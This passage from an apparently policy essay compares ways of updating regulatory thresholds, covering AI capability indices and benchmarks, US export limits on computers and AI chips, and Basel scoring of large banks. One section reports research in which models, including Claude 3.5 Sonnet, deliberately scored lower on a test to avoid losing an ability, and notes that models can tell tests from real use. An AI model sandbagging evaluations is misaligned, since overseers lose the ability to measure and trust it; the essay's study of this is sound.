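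The index has a good record of detecting changes of pace. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, around when companies began to focus on reinforcement learning and reasoning. Growth in METR's task lengths accelerated by 40% in October 2024, but loss showed no similar acceleration. On simulated data, the Rosetta Stone method reliably detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months, which is faster than any review procedure in the laws described so far.

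Which company is in the lead can distort that trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. Only OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024, and this put OpenAI ahead, so the frontier trend became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's progress accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, perhaps for the same reason, and the industry never became four times as fast. A rule that tied duties to the rate of progress at the frontier would have treated the two accelerations as separate, unexpected events.

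### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which it used for Kaplan's figures. The company adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, to public data on about 300 models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads Anthropic's graph as showing about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months.

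The estimated speedup in progress depended on where the analyst placed the change in trend. With the change at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. With the change one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. Anthropic published both estimates and did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Nine days later, it announced the next model, Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line.

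A formula that followed this index would have had to handle all of that without human judgement. If the threshold had been set ten points below the best model, it would have risen from about 143 to about 151 in two months, and every model scoring between those values would have been freed from its requirements because of a single model that Anthropic had not made public. If the formula had extended the latest growth rate, the choice of breakpoint would have more than doubled the result. A fixed score avoids both problems, because Mythos Preview would have crossed it once without changing anything for anyone else.

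The essay raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with independent ones. For older models, the two versions of the index agree closely. Epoch AI gives o1 142.3 and GPT-4.5 137.2, while Anthropic gives them 142.5 and 137. The largest difference among the models Kaplan lists is for o3, at 146.8 and 149. This agreement is reassuring but not surprising, since Anthropic took much of its data on other companies' models from Epoch AI. A regulator would care most about new models, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic can see the tests that determine the score of a new Anthropic model.

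Even with public tests, the result depends on how the evaluator runs the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made separate forecasts for models with basic tools and prompts and for models with carefully improved ones, because those improvements raise scores. Many entries in Epoch AI's table list a setting, such as "high" for GPT-5 or a long thinking allowance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A law would have to specify which setting counts, and developers add new settings with almost every release.

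### When the tests run out

METR's time horizon seems like a good unit for a legal threshold because it is easy to understand. METR paid programmers to complete a range of tasks and recorded how long they took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

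The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Thresholds of one working day and one working week would both have fallen inside it. The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as ones it completes, and the longest tasks took people only about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In a legal setting, the official who decided whether to include that task would have determined whether the model was covered.

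Longer tasks are expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt them. One person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. METR has since added harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. It also reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would outgrow a set of tasks with room for three doublings in less than a year. Lee sees a deeper problem in the kind of work METR can test, because real jobs involve other people, changing goals and results whose quality is a matter of opinion, and longer tasks have more of all three.

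MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier, shows how a benchmark saturates if nobody replaces it. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If legislators in 2023 had set a threshold at 95%, which would have looked like a sensible margin above GPT-4, the law would have covered only models that had memorised the answer key's errors.

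### Cheating upward and downward

Developers have so far wanted high scores, because high scores help them sell models. They can tune a model for particular benchmarks and choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4.

Companies near a legal threshold would want low scores instead of high ones, and low scores are easier to produce. A developer could run the test with poor prompts or allow little time for reasoning. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example, in which a developer stops a model from ever producing the letter Z. Its perplexity becomes infinite, however able it is otherwise. A more practical trick would be to leave text resembling the test out of pretraining and teach the missing skills afterwards. Keeping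 test questions secret would help less, because secrecy is meant to stop a model from doing too well.

Models may also underperform without their developer's help. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that high scores would lead to the removal of their arithmetic ability. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did worse. To do this in practice, a model has to recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not yet as well as people. The arithmetic experiment gave models an obvious reason to fail, so it shows that they can underperform deliberately but not how often they do. But a law with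 a published threshold would put a similar reason into the text used to train future models.

Pretraining loss is less exposed to this. An evaluator reads the probabilities directly from the raw model, before it is trained to pursue tasks, and doesn't need it to cooperate by answering questions. This measure would be the hardest for models to game, but it misses most of what they learn in later training.

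### The decisions inside the index

The only automatic step in applying a performance threshold is the last one, comparing a score with a number. Before that, someone has to choose the test text or benchmarks, the setting for the model, how to treat uncertain results, and who runs the test. Each of these choices can move a model across the threshold. Item response theory removes one choice by calculating each benchmark's weight from the data, so lobbyists can't argue over the weights. But they can still argue over which benchmarks to include. An index with many coding tests would give a higher rating to a company that specialises in code, so if the index were used in a law, that company would lobby for fewer coding tests.

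A performance index stays informative only if someone keeps adding harder tests, and whoever adds them in effect revises the threshold, even though its number never changes. Such an index is therefore closer to body-decided revision than its formula suggests. Legislators could freeze a version of the index, but leading models would eventually score near its maximum, as they did on MMLU. At the present pace, that might take a year or two. Consumer price indexes also depend on people's decisions, because statisticians regularly change the basket of goods. Pensioners and governments accept the result mainly because the statisticians follow published procedures and don't work for either of them.

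AI has no comparable office yet. Kaplan proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies and using independent testers, and thinks that attention from regulators might deter companies from gaming the numbers, according to The Rupture Brief. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they will sometimes conflict, as loss and benchmark scores have since 2023, and somebody must then decide which to rely on.

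The public index that comes closest to official quality belongs to Epoch AI, a private research group. Google DeepMind funded the research behind it and helped carry it out. This is ordinary for a scientific paper, but legislators would have to fund the index another way if its scores decided which of Google's models needed a licence.

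## United States export limits on computers and AI chips

The United States has limited exports of powerful computers for decades, and its officials have tried or proposed both indexing the limits automatically and having a body decide when to revise them. The rules apply to hardware, and the threshold is usually a measure of a machine's speed. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell anything faster to certain countries.

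The United States has mostly raised its export limits on computers. Once ordinary office machines are as fast as the supercomputers of a few years earlier, buyers can get them almost anywhere, so requiring a licence reduces American companies' sales without denying a rival much.

### The indexing clause of 1979

Section 5(g) of the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, headed "Indexing", let the Secretary of Commerce issue regulations that annually raised the performance levels at which goods required a licence. Goods that fell below the new level would come off the control list unless another department objected and the Secretary decided to keep them on.

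Suppose a regulation covered computers above 100 units of speed and raised that limit by 20% a year. The limit would be 120 after one year and about 249 after five. A computer rated at 110 would come off the list in the first year without anyone having to show that it was harmless. Under this clause, anyone who wanted to keep a control would have had to act, whereas under ordinary revision a control stays in place if officials do nothing.

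But the clause was optional. Congress did not specify how large the increases should be or what measure they should be tied to, so the Secretary would have had to choose a rate and defend it. Departments also had the right to object, which let them bring back case-by-case decisions.

There is little sign that Commerce used the clause for supercomputers. A subpanel on computer technology reported in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) that officials were still controlling supercomputers at a fixed 100 million floating-point operations per second, a speed experts expected desktop computers to pass that year. The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, which the subpanel thought no agency could handle. It asked for "a more flexible and timely indexing method", twelve years after Congress had authorised one. Commerce may have indexed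 the levels for other goods, but the clause evidently did not keep the best-known computer limit up to date.

The subpanel wanted officials to consider a relative threshold that would cover only the most powerful few per cent of computers, as measured by standard tests. Such a threshold would rise as computers improved, but it would also depend on how many slow machines were in use. If manufacturers sold a million more slow computers, the top 1% would grow by 10,000 machines, and the threshold would fall to cover existing computers that had been below it.

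The subpanel also recommended that controls expire after a set time that depended on the product's price. A machine costing $1 million or more might come off the list after ten years, and one costing $4,000 or less after two, though agencies could still object. The scheme would have been easy to administer because officials would need only a price and a date, but it assumed that expensive machines stay sensitive for longer.

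### Seven increases by presidential decision

In the 1990s the government measured computers' estimated peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Presidents raised the export limit by decision, without a formula. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to close allies in tier 1 needed no licence, and exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea in tier 4 were practically banned. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

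The table combines figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The limits from 1996 onward are those for civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Date of decision | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold |
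| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

Military buyers had a lower limit, set at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until the August 2000 decision applied the same limit to all tier 3 buyers. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

The limit rose almost a thousandfold overall, but unevenly. It did not change for three and a half years after January 1996. Then two presidents raised it five times in 30 months, by a factor of 27 in total. A company could safely predict that the limit would go up, but not when or by how much.

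Congress slowed part of this process. Russia had reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and in 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise this notification level, but the new level took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress.

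Because each new notification level took about six months to take effect, exporters repeatedly had to give notice under a number that President Clinton already considered out of date. In July 1999 he announced a level of 6,500 MTOPS, which took effect in February 2000. By then he was already announcing 12,500, which took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later he announced 28,000, for February 2001, and before that date he had raised the licence limit to 85,000.

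In October 2000 Congress cut the notice period to 60 days, and the increase that President Bush announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March. A waiting period lets legislators stop a bad decision, but the delay is worthwhile only if they learn something useful from the justification.

### What the justifications left out

The 1998 act required the president to cover three subjects: whether other countries sold comparable computers, every militarily significant use of computers up to the new limit, and the effect of those uses on national security. A formula based on computer speeds could have dealt with the first, but not the other two.

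GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the administration had hardly addressed the military questions. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report mentioned only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the president was exempting from the licence requirement. Defense officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for their own study and had chosen to report on three of the existing study's ten categories.

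The administration had based the new limit mainly on what industry expected to sell. Companies said that computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2001. The president set the limit just above that rating.

In March 2001, Westin (2001) called the justification inadequate in *Export Controls*, testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of GAO. Nine months later, the next administration did much the same as its predecessor. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had written to ask for a higher limit. In his December 2001 report to Congress, the president predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them.

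GAO contacted all ten companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making such a server in May 2002. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, and a market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. The Commerce Department had not formally studied what foreign companies sold. Its officials said that industry had made its case informally.

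The choice of reference machine explains most of the increase. The August 2000 report relied partly on a processor due that autumn and rated at 6,100 MTOPS, while a single Itanium was rated at 6,500. If the limit had followed the speed of the leading mass-market processor, it would have risen from 28,000 to about 30,000. It reached 190,000 because officials switched from computers with four or eight processors to one with 32. A formula would have had to specify the number of processors in advance, and changing that number would have been an obvious departure from the rule.

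Keeping the limit at 85,000 would have done little harm in the meantime. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above that level and approved 15. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

The decision mattered more for security. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. GAO also cited a 2001 Energy Department study, which concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials said the administration had set the new limit according to the market and what it believed it could control, not according to military uses.

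The Commerce Department disagreed with GAO, saying the review had been thorough. The State Department accepted that there were gaps but said the government could no longer control fast computers because buyers could link slower ones together. That argument has some force, but it supports reconsidering the whole system rather than choosing a limit of 190,000. Officials had a legal duty to use information that a formula would leave out, but they mostly relied on sales forecasts from companies that wanted a higher limit.

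### How linked computers defeated the measure

A buyer who couldn't get a licence for one fast computer could buy many slower ones and link them into a cluster. In 1999 Commerce's technical advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The licence limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 never exceeded 12,300 MTOPS that year. The August 2000 limit was still only two-fifths of what such a cluster could reach.

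Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. The limit therefore still caused a rival some trouble, but much less than one would expect from the number.

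MTOPS was also a poor measure of individual machines. It depended heavily on processor clock speed and left out how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that machines' actual performance could differ by a factor of two from what their MTOPS ratings implied. By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS had all called for an end to MTOPS as the basis of export controls. Its supporters replied that everybody could apply it and that nobody had agreed on a better measure.

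The president could not replace the measure himself. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO in 2002 that doing so would require a change in the law. Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on computers, but the 1998 act required him to keep them, so he raised the limit and recommended that Congress repeal the requirement. EU legislators avoided this problem in the AI Act by letting the Commission add indicators as well as change the threshold.

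### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have banned exports of advanced AI chips to countries such as China and Russia and severely limited exports to most others outside a small group of close allies, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. The rule also extended export controls to the weights of closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used at least 10^26 operations.

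A further provision tied this control to the most capable open-weight model, exempting closed models weaker than that one. Anybody can download an open-weight model, so guarding a weaker closed one achieves little. The 1979 act had applied the same reasoning to goods. It generally barred Commerce from requiring a licence for goods a rival could already get elsewhere in sufficient quantity and quality, unless the president found that lifting the control would harm national security.

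Unlike a threshold based on the largest training run, this kind of relative threshold is unaffected by a huge model unless the developer publishes it. Publication raises the limit for everyone, and nobody can reverse this because copies remain in circulation. One developer, including one in China, could therefore exempt every closed model weaker than its own. That is acceptable if the aim is only to protect secrets still worth protecting, since publication has already done the damage. Officials would still have to decide which of two models was more capable, and would face the measurement problems described in the previous section.

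Nobody found out how well this would work. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025.

### A limit that follows China's best chip

In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip that outperformed anything Chinese companies were mass-producing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), opposed the decision. In August he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to propose a "rolling technical threshold" for chip exports (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

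Moolenaar objected to limits based on American technology, such as letting China buy the fourth-best American chip. Under such a limit, every new American chip raises what China may buy, even if Chinese factories have made no progress. He wanted the United States to sell China only chips marginally better than the best China could make at a commercially relevant scale. Chinese companies would still have a reason to buy American chips but would gain little extra capability from them. The limit would rise only as fast as Chinese manufacturing improved, and American controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to slow that improvement.

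He turned the idea into a bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, which he introduced on 15 April 2026. It would work as follows:

1. Within 180 days of the law's enactment, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of chip performance, including processing power, memory and the speed of connections between chips.
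2. Within another 90 days, they report to Congress on the quality and quantity of AI hardware in China and other "countries of concern".
3. Within a year of enactment, and at least once a year after that, the Secretary sets an upper limit for exports. It can be no more than 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip.
4. A chip qualifies only if a company designs and makes it in China, in sustained production, and in a volume that could meet at least 25% of yearly demand from buyers in all the countries of concern.

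For example, if the best qualifying chip scored 1,000 on some measure, the limit could be at most 1,100. If no chip qualified, Commerce would deny all applications.

The 110% is a maximum, so the Secretary could set the limit at 90% instead, and the bill doesn't require Commerce to approve any sale below the limit. The Secretary could later lower the limit only with a written finding that a specific national security threat made this necessary, so a cautious Secretary would start low. The method combines automatic indexing with body-decided revision, since the Secretary chooses the number but a formula restricts the choice.

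The bill also limits quantity. Commerce would presume against a licence if the sale would bring the total AI hardware in the countries of concern, or available to their companies elsewhere, to more than 5% of the amount in the United States. In his letter, Moolenaar had suggested 10% for China and warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", which is the clustering problem again. Buyers can get around a limit on individual chips by linking thousands of permitted ones, but a limit on the total would prevent this if officials can count the chips.

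### Who measures, and who gains from a wrong answer

The 25% test depends on an estimate of demand that officials could easily get wrong. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. If those were all one model, it would meet the test only if total demand were 800,000 chips or fewer. American companies could sell chips up to 10% better than Huawei's if officials estimated demand at 750,000, but none if they estimated it at 850,000. Demand also depends on price and on whether buyers expect to get American chips, so the policy would affect the demand figure used to apply it.

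The policy could undo itself. One of the bill's stated aims is to crowd Chinese chips out of their home market. Suppose China's best chip covers 30% of demand, so American companies may sell something slightly better. If buyers switch and Chinese production falls to 20%, the Chinese chip no longer qualifies and Commerce has to deny new applications. Chinese production then recovers, and the market opens again. Another clause forbids lowering the limit from one assessment to the next without a security finding, and it is unclear from the bill how that fits with suddenly denying all new applications.

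China's government would have reasons to mislead the people measuring its chips. It would want them to overestimate how good its best chip is and how many its factories make, so that it could obtain better American chips. It would also want them to underestimate its total stock, to leave room under the 5% limit. It could do both by publicising one impressive chip while hiding data centres, smuggled hardware and computing power that its companies rent abroad.

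Exaggerating a chip's quality would be fairly hard, since American officials could buy one and test it. The requirement for sustained production also rules out a prototype made for show. But a chip can score well on the chosen measures and still be difficult to use. According to Moolenaar's letter, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed because of persistent technical problems. A manufacturer could raise the limit by improving its chips' scores on those measures without fixing such problems. Output is harder to verify than quality because verifying it requires information from inside Chinese factories.

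American chip sellers would benefit from a high estimate of Chinese capability, as computer makers did in 2001, while American AI developers that compete with Chinese ones would benefit from a low estimate. The bill gives the Director of National Intelligence part of the work, so Commerce would depend less on information from industry. However, some of the evidence would be in a classified annex, so outsiders could not fully check the calculation.

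The arrangement would be more predictable for companies than Commerce's present decisions in one respect, because a chip below this year's limit would normally stay below next year's. Chip sellers still couldn't calculate future limits, because they would have to forecast both Chinese manufacturing and the official assessment of it. *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards* argues that "objective metrics" would give American businesses a level playing field and protect national security. Although the measures would be objective, estimating demand and output would take a good deal of judgement.

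A limit based on Chinese chips would adjust to a sudden Chinese advance within about a year. If Huawei doubled the performance of a mass-produced chip, the permitted level could double at the next assessment. The limit would not adjust to better algorithms. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that Chinese developers could train an equally capable model next year with a tenth of the chips. Such progress would be a reason to lower the limit, but the bill allows that only for "a specific and identified national security threat", and gradual progress in algorithms may not count as one. The 5% limit would keep China's computing power small compared with America's, but it would not keep the capability of China's models below any fixed level.

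Some critics will object that the bill still lets China buy better chips than it can make. Moolenaar himself wrote in 2025 that selling even moderately better chips would undermine American AI companies. His answer is that the margin would be small, the total would be capped, and Chinese companies would stay dependent on American hardware. This works only if those companies want to buy it, and China's government can tell them to use domestic chips even when American ones are 10% better. A small advantage makes that instruction easier to follow.

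The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Commerce chooses its own limits

Commerce had already taken a different approach in January 2026, when it issued a final rule for two advanced chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It now reviews licence applications to sell them to China case by case, rather than presuming denial. Commerce set the technical limits itself, and exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers check who uses the chips, according to Lawfare. The government also collects a 25% tariff on covered chips bound for China.

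The rule opened the way to sales of two particular American products, rather than tying the limits to what China can make. That is close to the approach Moolenaar had criticised five months earlier. Commerce could act quickly because it needed no intelligence assessment or estimate of Chinese demand. But its reasons could also change quickly, and companies had no formula to work out which chip would be next.

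One part of the rule adjusts automatically. A company's shipments of each chip to China can't exceed 50% of that chip's sales in the United States, so the cap changes with those sales and needs no new decision. The cap is easy to calculate, but a seller could raise it by discounting an older chip in the United States. It also isn't tied to the total computing power in China, which could become large if several companies each sold half as many chips there as in the United States. The SCALE Act would keep a similar 50% condition and add the 5% limit to address this.

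Commerce's freedom to act was more useful against a problem that performance limits do not address. Chinese companies could use American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule to stop this, which Moolenaar's committee welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. A formula for chip speed would not have produced this rule. Commerce was not especially fast, however, since Moolenaar's letter had called remote access a loophole 15 months earlier.

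Congress now seems more interested in keeping the limits fixed than in adjusting them on a rolling basis. In late 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would freeze the existing limits for 30 months. Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 would remain the best chips those companies could sell to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act which would curb leading-edge AI chip* (2025). In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill. The act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (2026).

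A fixed limit on chips goes out of date more slowly than a fixed limit on training compute. At the rate Heim and Koessler used, chips will perform about 1.6 times as many operations per dollar after 18 months. Over the same period, the Epoch AI essay's best guess implies a 32-fold fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Companies would know the limit for those 18 months, and Congress would then have to decide again.

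## Bank size thresholds: scores, indexing and window dressing

Bank supervisors have better evidence of how companies respond to thresholds than the officials who set export limits, who mostly had to guess. Banks report detailed accounts throughout the year, so researchers can compare a bank's size on the day that determines its regulatory burden with its size at other times. Banking also has working examples of automatic indexing, including an international score that adjusts automatically every year and American dollar thresholds that will rise with consumer prices.

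### How the Basel Committee scores a bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the main international standards for banks. Its decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2026), and it relies on its members to carry them out. One standard covers banks so large and so entangled with others that governments would feel obliged to rescue them. These global systemically important banks must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do.

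The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out a score built from 13 indicators in five categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity. For each indicator, supervisors calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × the bank's amount / the sample total

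A bank with 3% of the sample's total for an indicator scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) on it. Supervisors average the indicators within each category, using slightly uneven weights in the replaceability category, and then average the five categories equally. The sample includes the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's systemically important banks and any that national supervisors add.

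A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and its score determines its "bucket". The table combines the capital requirements in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* with the November 2026 list reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in the bucket, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
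| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are) would need another €5 billion of capital if its score rose from 129 to 130.

### A cut-off that adjusts itself

The Committee fixed the cut-off at the end of 2012 and has not changed it since. Because a bank's score is based on its share of the sample total, the size needed to score 130 points rises as the total grows. If every bank grows by 10%, the total also grows by 10% and no score changes. The sample's total exposures, the Committee's measure of size, were €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013, and 130 basis points of that was €862 billion. By the end of 2024 the total was €112.3 trillion and the same share was €1,460 billion. The size needed to score 130 in that category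 had therefore risen 69% without a Committee decision.

The same framework also has a fixed threshold of €200 billion. Banks with exposures above it must publish their indicators even if they are too small for the main sample. If the threshold had risen in line with the sample's exposures since 2013, it would have reached about €339 billion by the end of 2024. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) describes a change that would raise it to €350 billion and cut the number of additional reporting banks by 60%. The Committee's decision would bring the threshold close to the level indexing would have produced, but only after many smaller banks had spent years reporting.

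Because a bank's score is based on its share of the total, it doesn't rise when a danger grows equally at every bank. If every bank doubled its holdings of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), no score would change. A bank's score can also rise when the bank has done nothing. The face value of the sample's privately negotiated derivatives fell from €640 trillion in 2013 to €503 trillion in 2017, so a bank that kept its own holdings constant would have scored 27% higher on that indicator. Exchange rates have a similar effect. Supervisors convert every bank's figures into euros, so American banks' scores go up when the dollar strengthens.

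The method does limit the supervisors' workload. The shares of each indicator add up to 10,000 points, so fewer than 80 banks could score 130 at once. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would not limit the workload, since any number of developers could train models above it.

### Shrinking for the new year

Most of the indicators are amounts on a single date, which has been the end of the bank's financial year. Suppose a bank has category scores of 150, 150, 150, 150 and 100. The average is 140, so the bank belongs on the list. If it cuts one category from 150 to 90 just before the reporting date, the average falls to 128 and the bank escapes the extra capital requirement, even if it rebuilds the position in January. It might do this by letting short-term loans to other banks run out, or by cancelling derivatives that offset one another. Supervisors call this window dressing,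 although the reported figures are accurate for that day.

A drop in December doesn't prove that banks are window dressing. Markets tend to be quiet then, and most banks' financial years end on 31 December, so an ordinary seasonal lull would look much the same. Researchers therefore need to compare banks that have more to gain from window dressing with banks that have less.

*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (2018), by Behn, Mangiante and colleagues at the European Central Bank, examined systemically important banks alongside other banks that report the same indicators. The group's later working paper, *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. The cuts were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance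 sheets were easier to adjust. The link with incentives is more convincing than the link with balance sheets, because banks with easily adjusted balance sheets probably do more trading, and trading may slow down in December anyway.

*Is window dressing by banks systemically important*, a policy note that uses a large sample of EU banks, also describes them as temporarily shrinking their balance sheets at year-end. The Basel Committee's own research includes *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a working paper based on data that supervisors collect from banks to study the effects of rules. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing and found sizeable adjustments in derivatives in particular.

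GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three associations of financial firms, told the Committee that its proposed reform was not "founded on robust evidence" of window dressing. The Committee believed its new evidence had ruled out the seasonal explanation, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. This dispute matters for deciding whether banks deserve blame, but much less for designing the rule. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, point out that seasonal swings also distort a measurement taken on a single date. If a bank is unusually small on 31 December, that day's figures understate its importance whatever the reason.

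Because scores are relative, window dressing also harms the banks that don't do it. Suppose banks that hold half of the sample total cut all their reported amounts by 10% for a day. The total falls by 5%, which raises an honest bank's score from 125 to 132, and that bank then has to raise capital.

### Averages instead of a single day

In March 2024 the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed that banks report averages over the whole year. The Committee considered averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end values. It saw benefits in daily values because they would remove any incentive to window-dress, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024).

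The table applies each option to the bank in the example, which can cut one category from 150 to 90 at any time. The table leaves out the small effect of this cut on the sample total.

| What the bank reports | Score after a cut on the last day of the year only | Days of cutting needed to leave the list |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 128 | 1 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 137 | 4 |
| Average of month-ends | 139 | 11 |
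| Daily average | 140 | about 320 |

Averaging quarter-end figures would do little to stop a determined bank, which would have to shrink on four days a year instead of one. Daily averages would require it to stay smaller for most of the year, which would actually make it less systemically important.

The Committee was still working on the change in 2025, as Markets Media reported, and reviewed it again in May 2026. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on 16 October, along with a consultation on the wider method. This was eight years after the first article by Behn and colleagues, although the Committee is supposed to review the method every three years. During that time the formula kept adjusting for the growth of banking, but it could not correct a flaw in how supervisors measured the banks.

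### When supervisors overrule the score

Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130 or place a bank in a bucket other than the one its score implies. They first apply the formula mechanically. A national authority may then propose a change for a particular bank, the Committee makes a recommendation, and the Financial Stability Board, the international body that publishes the list, decides with national authorities. The proposal must concern the damage the bank's failure would do, rather than how likely it is to fail, and include evidence that others can verify.

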